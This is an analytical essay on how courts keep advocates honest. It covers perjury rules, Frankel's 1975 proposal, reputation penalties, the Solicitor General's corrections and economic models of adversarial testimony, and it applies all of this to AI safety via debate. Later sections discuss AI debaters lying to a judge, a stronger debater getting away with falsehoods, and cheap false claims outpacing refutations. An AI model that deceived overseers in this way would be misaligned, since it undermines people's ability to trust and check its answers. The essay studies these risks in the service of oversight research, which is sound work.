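In Washington, D.C., a lawyer who can neither dissuade a client from lying on the stand nor withdraw without seriously harming him may let him tell his story in his own words. Under the D.C. Bar's published rule, she may not ask questions to draw out the lie or rely on it in her closing speech. This keeps her from actively helping him lie, but a judge who notices that she has stopped asking questions may guess why. Jurors may not notice. *Prevention of False Testimony and Reasonable Remedial Measures* says that this kind of testimony is a last resort in places that allow it, and that lawyers typically try to withdraw first.

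Withdrawal doesn't solve the problem either. English barristers must stop acting if a client refuses to let them correct a known lie, but they may not tell the court why. The client can then hire someone else and keep quiet about the truth, so the court may still hear the lie even though the first barrister has been honest and kept the client's confidence.

### Frankel's proposal

Frankel argued that American courts ranked truth too low, and that lawyers should consider putting the discovery of facts ahead of the client's interests. His lecture ended with a draft rule that went well beyond lawyers' duties at the time and their current duties under the Model Rules.

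| Frankel's draft of 1975 | Model Rules today |
|---|---|
| Report relevant evidence and witnesses that the lawyer does not plan to use | No general duty, except when the other side is absent |
| Prevent or report untrue statements by clients and witnesses | Similar duty, if the lawyer knows that material evidence is false |
| Prevent or report omissions that make a statement misleading | No general duty |
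| Question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth | No such duty |
| Treat lawyers as knowing what reasonable diligence would have shown them | Mostly actual knowledge |

The draft would have required a lawyer to correct misleading omissions as well as lies, so it would have covered answers like Bronston's. Frankel took this wording from a federal securities rule, and argued that lawyers could hardly call the standard impossible when their business clients already had to meet it. The draft's last line would also have made it pointless for a lawyer to avoid asking questions.

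But the draft exempted information that the lawyer reasonably believed to be privileged, which would normally include a client's private confession. The draft would mainly have affected evidence from other people. For example, a lawyer who found a neighbour who had seen the defendant leave the house would have had to tell the prosecution. Even an innocent client who paid for a thorough investigation could have ended up paying to collect evidence for the other side. Frankel saw some of these difficulties himself. He asked why clients should pay lawyers with divided loyalties, and called the idea of handing over all evidence possibly "visionary or outrageous, or both."

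The University of Pennsylvania Law Review (1975) printed replies by Freedman and another law professor, H. Richard Uviller, in the same issue. Freedman thought Frankel's proposals were radical and wrong. Albert Alschuler, also a law professor, was more sympathetic. In *The Search for Truth Continued, the Privilege Retained*, a later response to Frankel's developing views, he accepted much of the criticism of the adversary system but disagreed about the remedy.

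The argument between Frankel and Freedman lasted for decades. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), Freedman objected that Frankel's limits on confidentiality would put other people's interests ahead of the client's. Frankel replied that he remembered raising a much narrower question, whether a lawyer could break a confidence if her client had admitted to a crime for which somebody else was in prison or facing execution.

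By then the profession had turned against Freedman's position on client perjury but had not accepted Frankel's general duty to pursue the truth. Frankel deserves little credit for the one close match in the table, because the ABA's earlier code already told lawyers to reveal some frauds by their clients. In 1999 he expected the system to change "only at a glacial pace".

### The lawyer as a filter

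The strongest argument for the present duties depends on lawyers refusing to pass on lies, not on their seeking the whole truth. A lawyer has little reason to risk her licence for a lie that would mostly benefit her client. A client who wants to lie in court must therefore either deceive his own lawyer or find one who will take that risk.

Lawyers are also in a good position to detect lies because they hear the client's story early, read his documents and prepare him to testify. They can stop a lie before the judge hears it, which matters most when the other side could not expose it. A prosecutor would have struggled to disprove Whiteside's claim that he had seen something metallic, but Whiteside's own lawyer could challenge it because Whiteside had told him something different before.

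The duty to disclose makes a lawyer's refusal to keep quiet more credible, because she can tell the client that she has no choice. According to the Nebraska comments, a client could otherwise reject her advice and insist on her silence, which would make her a party to the fraud. But this works only if clients know about the duty, and those who do have a reason to hide the truth from their lawyers, as Freedman feared.

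Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 clients would like to lie. If lawyers promise complete secrecy, 50 of the clients confide in them, and the lawyers talk 60% of those out of lying, which stops 30 lies. If lawyers must disclose perjury, they stop 95% of the lies they hear about, but they stop more lies overall only if at least 32 of the 50 clients still confide in them. Neither Frankel nor Freedman had measurements that could settle which rule would stop more lies in practice.

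Hiding the truth from a lawyer can hurt the client, though, which supports the case for disclosure. A lawyer who doesn't know that her client was near the scene cannot prepare for the security video that shows him there. If he then lies to the court, he may face the prosecutor's questions about the video with no warning and no plausible answer.

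## Reputation with judges and opponents as a penalty for lying

Professional discipline requires proof of what a lawyer knew, but a judge who has stopped trusting her can act without it. He can ask for documents where he used to accept her word, check every case she cites, and refuse her the benefit of the doubt on close questions. He doesn't have to explain this, and she usually can't appeal it. On the second view of what keeps advocates honest, this prospect matters more than any fine, because a lawyer who works in the same few courts for thirty years can't do her job well if many of the judges distrust her.

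Opposing lawyers can also punish a lawyer who lies. *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), by the law professors Gilson and Mnookin, distinguishes observable misconduct, which the victim knows happened, from verifiable misconduct, which the victim can prove to a court. Suppose a lawyer promises her opponent that her client has handed over every relevant email, and he later finds a missing one that she had plainly read. He may be unable to prove that she lied rather than forgot, but he can refuse to take her word again, demand formal written answers to everything, and warn his colleagues.

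A lawyer can damage her reputation without breaking any rule, for example by staying silent about something she has no duty to disclose. A judge who decides in her favor and later learns what she left out may feel deceived and question her more closely next time.

### What a judge's trust is worth

In the invented case from the opening section, a lie was worth 2,000 on average, after subtracting the damage done when the other side exposes it. Suppose a judge's trust is worth 1,000 to the lawyer in each later case before him, and she permanently loses all of it if he finds out she lied.

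Her total loss depends on how many later cases there will be. Economists describe this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit in the next case counts compared with the same benefit today. Here it can stand for the chance, after each case, that she will appear before this judge again. If the discount factor is *d*, the trust she would lose is worth

1,000 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = 1,000 × *d* / (1 − *d*)

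| Discount factor | Average number of later cases | Value of the judge's trust | Chance of discovery that cancels the gain of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 99,000 | about 2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 19,000 | about 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9,000 | about 22% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | even certain discovery is not enough |

The lawyer at the top of the table is a local specialist who sees this judge constantly, and a 2% chance of discovery is enough to deter her from lying. The lawyer at the bottom is from another state and will probably see the judge at most once more. She gains 2,000 by lying and can lose only 1,000.

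In the original example, the other side exposed the lie 20% of the time. At that rate, the local specialist expects to lose 19,800 in future trust, almost ten times the gain from the lie. Lying is a net loss on average for a lawyer who expects more than ten later cases before the same judge.

A client might offer to pay the lawyer for the risk, but the specialist would want at least 19,800 for a lie worth 2,000 to the client, so they could not agree on a price. Gilson and Mnookin describe a lawyer's reputation as an investment that she forfeits if she misbehaves, and conclude that clients cannot corrupt her as long as the investment is worth more than any bribe they would pay.

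That condition fails when the stakes are high enough. If a lie gains 200,000 in a case worth 10,000,000, even the certain loss of 99,000 in future trust would not deter it.

The reputation penalty can also fail near the end of a career. A lawyer who knows that this is her last case before a judge has no future trust with that judge to protect. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, illustrates a related problem with a chain store that has outlets in 20 markets and might fight the first competitor to scare off the rest. In the twentieth market, the store has no reason to fight because there are no later competitors to scare off. Competitors can work this out, which removes the reason to fight in the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning would remove a lawyer's reputational reason for honesty if everyone knew exactly how many cases remained.

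In practice nobody knows how many times opponents will meet, and Gilson and Mnookin point out that cooperation can survive if each meeting is likely enough to lead to another. It can also survive when the number of meetings is known, if there are enough of them and people believe that at least a few of the others always cooperate.

### Learning, remembering and telling lawyers apart

The prospect of future cases before the same judge deters a lawyer from lying only if the judge would learn about the lie, usually from the other side. Like the other outside penalties, reputation is therefore weakest as a deterrent where rebuttal is weak.

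The penalty also depends on the judge remembering the lie. Suppose that the specialist with a discount factor of 0.99 practises in a busy city court, where there is a 10% chance between one case and the next that the judge forgets what she did. Her effective discount factor falls to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the value of the trust at risk falls from 99,000 to about 8,200. The lie would be worthwhile unless the chance of discovery were above 24%. Written opinions that criticise a lawyer by name help preserve the penalty, because a judge who has never met her can find them years later.

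Jurors decide one case and go home, so a lawyer who misleads them risks her reputation only with the presiding judge and the lawyers watching.

Finally, the judge has to be able to tell one advocate from another. If 100 lawyers in a government office share a single reputation, and the office loses 99,000 when one of them lies, the liar's share of the loss is 990. She would gain by lying unless her colleagues or supervisors punished her for damaging their credibility, so a shared reputation deters lying only as well as the office's own discipline does.

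### Lawyers who meet again

The idea that frequent litigants behave differently goes back to law professor Marc Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. It contrasts "one-shotters", who rarely go to court and usually include people getting divorced, with "repeat players", such as insurance companies, who go often. Galanter argued that repeat players have several advantages, including expertise, familiarity with court officials and a reputation that makes their bargaining positions believable. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, points out that Galanter's essay also attributes their success to greater resources. A repeat player's win rate is therefore weak evidence of whether judges trust it.

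Gilson and Mnookin built their argument on the fact that most clients litigate rarely while their lawyers do so repeatedly. In their example, two people dispute $100, and each can either volunteer all the relevant information or hide the unfavourable part. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide information, each spends $15 to uncover some of what the other hid and ends up with $35. If only one hides it, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. Each does better by hiding information whatever the other does, so both hide it and end up with $35.

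Two clients who will never meet again have no reason to keep a promise to be open with each other, so they cannot easily escape this trap. But each can hire a lawyer who is known for openness and would lose that reputation by hiding things. If one client does this and the other hires a combative lawyer, the first can switch to a combative lawyer before the case gets going. In this account, reputation can lead lawyers to disclose more than the duty of candor requires.

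To see whether anyone practised law this way, Gilson and Mnookin studied divorce lawyers in northern California. After discussions with 20 specialists at a retreat, they interviewed five members of an elite association in depth, three known as problem-solvers and two as fighters. The lawyers readily described one another, and their descriptions matched. The problem-solvers generally exchanged documents informally with colleagues they trusted, and several said they turned away clients who wanted a fight. Gilson and Mnookin called these findings only suggestive because the sample was tiny.

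Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, tested the idea on roughly 2,000 federal civil cases that began in eastern Pennsylvania in 1994. They added the names of lawyers and firms to an existing database to identify lawyers who opposed each other more than once. Pairs of opposing clients seldom met again, but lawyers often did. Cases between lawyers who met repeatedly ended sooner and were more likely to settle, after allowing for some lawyers being faster than others.

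Quick settlement is consistent with trust between opposing lawyers, but it is an indirect measure of honesty. Two lawyers may settle quickly because each believes what the other says about the evidence, because they have learned what similar cases are worth, or because they want to spare each other trouble at their clients' expense.

A larger study, *When Friends Become Foes* (Uribe, Sytch and Kim, 2019), followed 21,757 lawyers through 4,913 American intellectual property lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2015. It looked at opposing lawyers who had once worked on the same side of another case. When their clients had never sued each other before, the lawyers' shared history was associated with a drop in the estimated chance of a trial from 19% to about 5%. When the clients had sued each other before, it was associated with a rise to about 27%.

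Uribe and colleagues argue that lawyers in the second group picked fights to convince suspicious clients of their loyalty. As evidence, they found that opposing lawyers with a shared past made fewer voluntary agreements on procedure when their clients had a history of conflict. The estimates of 5% and 27% describe extreme cases, and all the opposing lawyers had worked together before in only 34 lawsuits. Across all lawsuits between competing or previously hostile clients, the raw percentages were much closer, at 26% when the lawyers had a shared past and 23% when they didn't. Still, the result fits Gilson and Mnookin's own worry that an important enough client can push a lawyer into sacrificing her reputation.

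### The Solicitor General

The Solicitor General, who represents the U.S. government in the Supreme Court, has about as much reason to protect a reputation as any advocate. The office has only about twenty lawyers, who take part in most of the cases the Court hears, before nine justices who often serve for decades. The justices also regularly ask for the office's opinion on cases in which the government isn't a party.

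Solicitors General have sometimes protected this standing by giving up cases the government had won. In a "confession of error", the Solicitor General tells the Court that a lower court was wrong to rule for the government. In *Young v. United States* (1942), the government conceded that it should not have won a doctor's conviction under a federal drug law. The justices said they still had to examine the question themselves, then agreed and reversed the conviction. On the reputation theory, admitting mistakes makes the office's other statements more believable, which is worth more than the occasional lost conviction.

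Advocates can also lose credibility when they concede a point but are not candid about why. In 2012, government lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Secretary of Labor had changed position "upon further reflection". Chief Justice John Roberts replied at the hearing that it would be more candid to say there was a new Secretary, and complained that the Court was seeing a lot of this. For reputation to work as a penalty, judges must notice such patterns across cases, as Roberts did.

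The Solicitor General's office wins unusually often, but researchers disagree about why. The political scientist Kevin McGuire, in *Explaining Executive Success in the U.S. Supreme Court* (1998), attributed the advantage to experience, because other lawyers who had argued as often did just as well. Ryan Black and Ryan Owens, in *A Built-In Advantage* (2013), matched the office's cases with very similar ones argued by comparable outside lawyers and found that the office still won more often. Neither study could measure candor directly. Experienced lawyers may win because the justices trust them, because they are better at the job, or because they choose stronger cases. The Solicitor General turns down many requests from government agencies to appeal, which would raise the office's win rate even if the justices gave its lawyers no extra trust.

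The Solicitor General's office's conduct in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is hard to reconcile with a strong reputational penalty for lying. The Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Solicitor General Charles Fahy knew of a naval intelligence report that found only a small minority of them might be dangerous, but he did not tell the justices about it. Justice Department lawyers also knew that other agencies had contradicted army claims about illegal signalling along the coast. Fahy later became a federal appeals judge and died in 1979. In the early 1980s, researchers found the documents and a federal judge set aside Fred Korematsu's conviction. Acting Solicitor General Neal Katyal publicly acknowledged the failure in 2011.

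The second correction concerned *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a case about when courts should pause a deportation while they consider an appeal. The government had told the Court that it had a policy and practice of helping people return if they won after being deported. The justices relied on this when they wrote that deportation does not automatically cause irreparable harm. Immigrant groups then sued for the emails behind the statement. In 2012, after a judge ordered the release of some of them, the office wrote to the Court that the process for returning people had been less reliable than it had implied in its brief.

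In *Demore v. Kim* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed the government to detain some immigrants without a bail hearing during deportation proceedings, partly because it understood from official figures that detention was short, at about five months for people who appealed. In 2016 the Solicitor General's office told the Court that the figures were wrong and that the average for people who appealed had been 382 days.

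The *Demore* figures appear to have been a mistake rather than a lie, and the 2016 letter is fair evidence that reputation matters. The office wrote it while another detention case was pending before the same Court, so silence would have been risky. But the three corrections came 67, 3 and 13 years after the decisions they concerned, too late to affect them, and mostly embarrassed people who had not made the original statements. In the later detention case, *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), the government won its main argument anyway.

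### Judges who stopped trusting the government

Government lawyers in lower courts also benefit from a shared reputation, which is partly written into law. Under the "presumption of regularity", judges assume that officials have done their jobs properly and for honest reasons unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for deference doctrine* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), a lawyer who spent 33 years at the Justice Department explains that if an agency says it has given the court a complete file on a decision, a challenger must offer some reason to doubt this before the judge will look into it. The presumption saves courts a great deal of checking and saves the government from having to hand over documents, so losing it can be burdensome.

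Since January 2025, federal judges have repeatedly said that the government is losing their trust. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), an online study since updated, counted 90 cases up to March 2026 in which judges expressed distrust of the government's information or statements. The count excluded cases brought by immigrants challenging their detention, and there were at least 150 more of those by June 2026.

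The consequences spread beyond the lawyers who had caused the problem. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in Washington, D.C., Zia Faruqui, refused to keep one of his orders secret indefinitely. He cited the department's behaviour in other courts and wrote, "High deference is out; trust, but verify is in." In February 2026 a New Jersey judge, Christine O'Hearn, wrote that the presumption had been "undeniably eroded" both in her district and nationally. Six days later another New Jersey judge quoted her in agreement. According to ProPublica, the judges raising these doubts include nominees of both parties, some chosen by President Trump.

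Judges notice when they cannot trust an advocate, remember it, tell one another, and make that advocate's later cases harder. It is much less clear that this deterred anyone. Just Security counted 78 cases of distrust in the first year, or 6.5 a month, and 12 more in the following two months, or 6 a month, so the rate barely fell despite a year of public rebukes.

These counts depend on how many lawsuits people bring, include carelessness as well as deceit, and don't measure what share of the government's statements were false. Appeals courts may overturn some of the judges' rulings. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Losing Trust in Justice Dept., Judges Call Out Its Lawyers' Behavior* notes that the department has defended its lawyers. The department's lawyers might also have made more false statements if judges had not lost trust in the department.

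Even so, the penalty could be weak. A government lawyer who expects to leave within months has little future credibility to lose, and she shares the department's credibility with thousands of colleagues. Her supervisors may also punish candor. Just Security lists a case in which the department put a lawyer on leave for complying with his duty of candor to the court. Former employees told Bloomberg Government that new policies discouraged lawyers from questioning information from agencies (*Under Trump, DOJ Makes Errors in Court, Testing Judges' Patience*). A lawyer in that position has more to lose by correcting a false statement, which risks her job, than by repeating it, which mainly risks the department's reputation.

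Some critics doubt that the government ever earned its special treatment. In *The Death Of Regularity* (2026), the defence lawyer who writes the blog *Simple Justice* recalled arguing with Richard Kopf, then a federal judge, who believed that prosecutors and federal agents deserved trust until somebody proved otherwise. The lawyer thought they were no more truthful than defence lawyers. If he was right, judges were trusting them because of their jobs rather than a record of honesty, and a prosecutor could mislead a court for some time before she faced any penalty.

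### Reputations that reward something else

An advocate might want a reputation for something other than honesty. Galanter's repeat players protect their credibility as opponents who will carry out their threats, and Rasmusen's chain store likewise fights one competitor to frighten off the next. An insurer that contests every small claim may lose money on each one and still profit, because later claimants accept low offers. The formula for a judge's trust applies equally well to an opponent's fear, so protecting a reputation does not necessarily mean being honest.

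Clients choose lawyers partly by how often they win, and they mostly see the result of a case, though the judge may remember that the lawyer shaded the facts. A few clients may even prefer a lawyer known for bending the rules, as the combative lawyers in the California divorce interviews attracted spouses who wanted a fight. Lawyers who value a good name with judges therefore have to turn some business away, which is easier for someone with many small clients than for someone who depends on one large company.

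Frequent contact between opponents can also make lies less likely to be exposed. A lawyer who will face the same opponent next month may let a doubtful statement pass, expecting the same favour in return. This concern arises in the large American proceedings that gather thousands of similar lawsuits before one judge. Burch and Williams, in *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (2017), found the same lawyers leading case after case on both sides, and saw reason to worry that plaintiffs were getting less than they should. Bradt and Rave, in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019), accept that the danger is real but argue that experienced leaders bring one-time plaintiffs enough bargaining power to be worth the risk.

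Legal communities have also grown. Gilson and Mnookin report that the number of American law firms with more than 50 lawyers rose from 38 in the late 1950s to 508 in 1985. In a small town, a lawyer may face the same opponent several times a year. In Los Angeles, even members of the elite divorce lawyers' association seemed to fight more than their San Francisco counterparts, apparently because they met each other less often. Gilson and Mnookin add that complicated cases make it harder to tell a hostile move from a misunderstanding, so lawyers in large communities have less experience of each other and can rely on it less.

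England limits this problem by keeping its specialist courtroom lawyers in a fairly small profession, where they often meet in and out of court. Elsewhere, formal records could replace personal memory. *Formalizing Legal Reputation Markets* (2012) compares two possible systems for supplying information that clients rarely have about how lawyers negotiate.

### Expert witnesses

Reputation should deter expert witnesses from lying especially well. Many testify for a living, and in federal civil cases a paid expert must generally disclose her fee and list the cases in which she has testified over the previous four years. An opposing lawyer can look up her earlier testimony and ask her about any contradiction in front of the jury. If a judge excludes her opinion as unreliable, every later opponent can ask about that too.

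But the lawyers who decide whether an expert witness works again want someone who will support their side. A lawyer who receives an unhelpful opinion can often decline to call the expert and look for another. Suppose that an honest expert supports the side that hires her half of the time, while a flexible one does so 90% of the time. The flexible expert will get more repeat business, as long as jurors still find her convincing. She benefits most if the lawyers who hire her expect her support and everyone else believes she is independent.

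The Texas psychiatrist James Grigson testified for the prosecution in more than 100 death penalty trials. He often claimed to be certain that a defendant would be violent again, sometimes without having examined him. The American Psychiatric Association expelled him in 1995 for this kind of testimony, but prosecutors continued to call him.

Experts may also lean towards the side that hired them without intending to deceive anyone. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on standard tests of risk. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. Fear of being caught in a lie would do little to correct an expert who believes her own score,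 and jurors will hear that other experts disagree only if the opposing side tells them.

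## The case that rebuttal alone keeps advocates honest

Fines, disbarment and a judge's distrust rarely follow a lie unless the other side exposes it. One could therefore argue that those penalties hardly matter. In the invented case from the opening section, a lie is not worth telling once the chance of exposure reaches 25%, even without a fine. A fine of 50,000 for every exposed lie would therefore change the advocate's decision only if that chance lay between about 11% and 25%. Below 11%, she would pay the fine too seldom for it to deter her.

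Exposure also has strengths that outside penalties lack. A fine of 50,000 means little in a case worth 10,000,000, but the break-even rate of exposure stays at 25%, because a liar exposed in a bigger case also loses more. Exposure works on an advocate who is about to retire, and it requires no proof of what she believed. It can also counter statements that are true but misleading. Bronston's answer about his company's Swiss account would have helped him little if the creditor's lawyer had put the Geneva bank records in front of him.

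All of this assumes that an opponent can expose a lie to the judge. Economists have built several models of advocates with opposing interests, which differ mainly in what makes lying difficult.

### Facts that advocates can hide but not fake

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties provide verifiable information, so they can withhold facts but cannot invent them.

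Suppose a roofer sues a homeowner for unpaid work. Both have the same file of work logs and emails, and the whole file shows that she owes him 60,000. The judge knows nothing about roofing and believes whatever he sees. The roofer produces only the logs with the longest hours, which point to 90,000. The homeowner can save money by producing the emails in which the roofer agreed to redo some faulty work for free. If she leaves out other pages and the figure drops to 40,000, the roofer gains by producing those. Even this gullible judge ends up at 60,000, because any other figure costs one of the parties money, and that party can prove the mistake by showing more of the file.

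A shrewder judge might not need the homeowner. Suppose he knows that the roofer has the complete file and that it supports some multiple of 10,000, from 10,000 to 100,000. A roofer with proof of 100,000 would show all of it, so one who holds something back can be owed 90,000 at most. But then a roofer with proof of 90,000 would show everything too, and so on down to 10,000. The judge can therefore assume that anything missing from the file is as unfavorable to the roofer as possible. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is this sophisticated and knows enough about the facts at issue and the parties' interests. With a weaker judge, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a trial or an AI debate they are, since whatever one side wins the other loses.

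Because proof costs money, small errors can go uncorrected. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) begins with a plaintiff and a defendant who both know the true damages and can each pay a fixed cost to prove them. Suppose the judge would award 100,000 without further evidence, and proof costs 5,000. The plaintiff testifies only if the true figure is at least 105,000, and the defendant only if it is 95,000 or less. In between, both stay silent and the judge awards 100,000, so the judge's error is never larger than the cost of correcting it. At most one side testifies, because one proof settles the question.

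Silence is harder to interpret when a party may have failed to find the evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a dispute in which each side can spend money on a search that may turn up two documents, one or none. A plaintiff who produces a single favourable document might be hiding another. The defendant's lawyer can cross-examine her about this, but he will choose questions that make her look evasive whether or not she is. In the model, cross-examination alone moved some of the risk of a wrong decision from one side to the other without reducing it, given the evidence the parties had found. It also made searching less worthwhile, so decisions tended to get worse overall. Allowing the plaintiff's own lawyer to question her again afterwards reduced the errors, although both sides still had less reason to search. So even when nobody can forge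 evidence, as in this model, an attack on someone's honesty needs a reply before it reliably helps a judge.

### Falsehoods that cost something to produce

Because witnesses exaggerate and documents can be forged, Emons and Fluet's model in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* lets both parties misstate the damages at a cost. A claim *d* units from the truth costs the party ½*d*², on top of the fixed cost of testifying, so a slight exaggeration costs almost nothing and each further step costs more than the last. They gave the example of expert witnesses who charge more the more they distort the truth.

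Suppose the true damages are 50 and the judge hears only the plaintiff. Each extra unit she claims raises the award by one unit. Once she is exaggerating by *d*, exaggerating slightly more costs her *d* per extra unit, so she stops at *d* = 1 and claims 51. The judge understands her incentives, subtracts 1 and awards 50.

If the defendant also testifies, the judge averages the two reports. An extra unit of exaggeration now moves the award by only half a unit, so each side stops at *d* = 0.5. The plaintiff claims 50.5, the defendant claims 49.5, and the judge again awards 50. Each party exaggerates half as much as it would if it testified alone, and the total spent on distortion falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

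The award is right in both cases, though, because the judge knows exactly how much exaggeration to expect, so the second party reduces wasted effort but does not improve accuracy. The model is therefore better evidence that opponents restrain each other than that they protect a judge who would otherwise be fooled.

Having the parties take turns may help further. Emons and Fluet found an equilibrium in which the plaintiff speaks first and both parties tell the truth. In an equilibrium, no one gains by changing strategy alone. If the plaintiff overstated the damages, the defendant would understate them in reply, and the judge would blame her for the gap and rely on the defendant's report. But the equilibrium with half a unit of exaggeration on each side also remains possible, and Emons and Fluet conceded that it is unclear why the parties would settle on the truthful one.

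The penalty for lying that stops the plaintiff at 51 is separate from the verdict. She bears it whatever the judge decides, even if nobody notices the exaggeration. If the penalty were *k* times as large, she would exaggerate by 1/*k* without an opponent and by 1/(2*k*) with one. With *k* = 0.1, that means 10 units without an opponent and 5 with one. The opponent halves the exaggeration, but its size still depends on the penalty, and at *k* = 0 nothing limits it.

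Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) lists several sources of such costs: the effort of falsifying something, penalties if somebody later detects the lie, and people's dislike of lying. Rebuttal was supposed to make the last two, legal penalties and conscience, unnecessary. Emons and Fluet left perjury penalties out of their model because they considered perjury law ineffective, so the lying cost in their model mainly represents the effort of fabrication. Forging an invoice or finding a willing expert takes real effort, but an AI debater can write a false sentence as easily as a true one.

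Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, relies even more heavily on the cost of evidence. In his model, evidence is useful because it costs different amounts to people who have behaved differently. For instance, a haulage firm that gave its drivers their rest breaks can print the logs, while a firm that did not must forge them and persuade the drivers to back them up. Fining firms that fail to produce the logs can therefore encourage rest breaks even if no judge ever works out what happened.

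### Experts who always contradict each other

In *Dueling experts and imperfect verification*, Yee (2008) considers a judge who cannot reliably tell good evidence from bad. Each side hires an expert. An expert who has good evidence for his side presents it, and one who has none produces bad evidence, which proves nothing. The experts contradict each other in every case, so the judge learns nothing from their disagreement. But one of them always presents whatever good evidence is available.

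Whether the judge benefits depends on how well he can tell good evidence from bad. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he correctly identifies good evidence 80% of the time and bad evidence 70% of the time. Faced with one expert who has good evidence and one who has bad, he judges both correctly 56% of the time and both wrongly 6% of the time. In the remaining 38% the two look alike and he guesses, so he sides with the good evidence in 75% of all cases. If he could identify each kind 90% of the time, he would side with the good evidence in 90% of cases. In Yee's published result, accuracy also depends on the experts, including their ability to persuade a judge with the good evidence they have.

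Real juries may do worse, because hearing one expert from each side hides how many other experts agree with each one. Haw, an antitrust law expert, argued that even if 99 experts would say the world is round, the other side needs to find only one who disagrees (Vanderbilt University, 2012). The side with the 99 can tell the jury about them, but jurors then have to decide whether to believe that too.

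The two sides may also be badly matched. Researchers writing for ProMarket argue that defendants in American class actions will outspend plaintiffs on expert witnesses, and they want courts to appoint their own experts more often. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that an AI debater much stronger than its opponent may get away with lies the opponent cannot refute, but debaters trained through self-play have the advantage of starting out evenly matched.

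### When talk is free

Economists call statements cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making them, true or false, and the listener cannot check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. They found that the speaker can credibly convey only a rough range, and that the listener generally learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

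Suppose a repair will cost somewhere between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely, and a surveyor who knows the cost wants the judge to settle on a figure 10 above it. If the judge believed exact numbers, the surveyor would add 10 to each one, so the judge cannot believe them. The surveyor can still credibly say "low" for costs below 30 and "high" for costs above 30. The judge then picks the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If the cost is 30, the surveyor wants 40, which is equally far from both. At lower costs he prefers 15 and at higher costs he prefers 65, so he has no reason to misreport. If he wanted a figure 25 or more above the true cost, the judge could learn nothing from him.

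Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover the extreme case, in which the speaker gains exactly what the listener loses. Cheap talk then leaves neither of them better off than babbling, in which messages carry no information.

Adding an opponent does not solve this. Suppose two debaters both know the answer, can say anything without penalty, and cannot prove any of it, and the judge reacts only to their words. The debaters then face the same contest whichever of them is right, because each has the same sentences available and the judge reacts to them in the same way. If both play as well as possible, the debater with the true answer has the same chance of winning as it would have with the false one. Irving and colleagues similarly pointed out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

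For rebuttal to work, something must make the true side easier to defend. The models supply different things:

| Model | What holds liars back | What the judge gets |
|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Nobody can fake facts | The truth, if interests are opposed enough |
| Emons and Fluet, with falsification | Bigger lies cost more | The truth, after correcting for exaggeration |
| Yee | The judge can partly tell good evidence from bad | The available good evidence, which he may misjudge |
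| Sobel and Crawford | Nothing except the speaker's partly shared interests | A rough range, or nothing |

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would give the true side this kind of advantage. If the claim held, they hoped that both debaters would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they could, that training through self-play could bring them close to that point, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. They also wrote that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

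They expected it to be true because a false conclusion usually has a false part. Their example was counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 180 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. Bob asks her to split the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two figures must add up to 180, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half, and so on. After ten rounds the argument has narrowed to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range of about a trillion numbers would take 40 rounds. Alice has to invent new figures at every step, while Bob only has to know which one is false.

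Ordinary claims can work in a similar way, because a lie has to fit the facts around it. In a game about a hidden photograph, Alice might say that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who is pretending that the picture shows a dog, replies that the spot is a blade of grass. Alice points out that a blade of grass would continue above or below the spot. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the players knew what they were doing.

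They also ran a small computer experiment in which two players revealed pixels from a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. When the players revealed six pixels between them, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could leave the choice open. A lawyer who gets a witness to commit to exact times before producing the phone records would expect this, because lying is harder when the liar is held to one story. But the players could not fake a pixel, so this experiment resembles the roofer's file more than a debate in which both sides can assert anything.

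### Lies that are expensive to refute

Critics can point out that some falsehoods take much longer to refute than to state. Suppose each debater has 150 words, a plausible false claim takes 10, and a proper refutation takes 60. A dishonest debater can make fifteen false claims, and its opponent can answer only two. Emons and Fluet assumed that lying burdens the liar, but here the burden falls on the honest debater.

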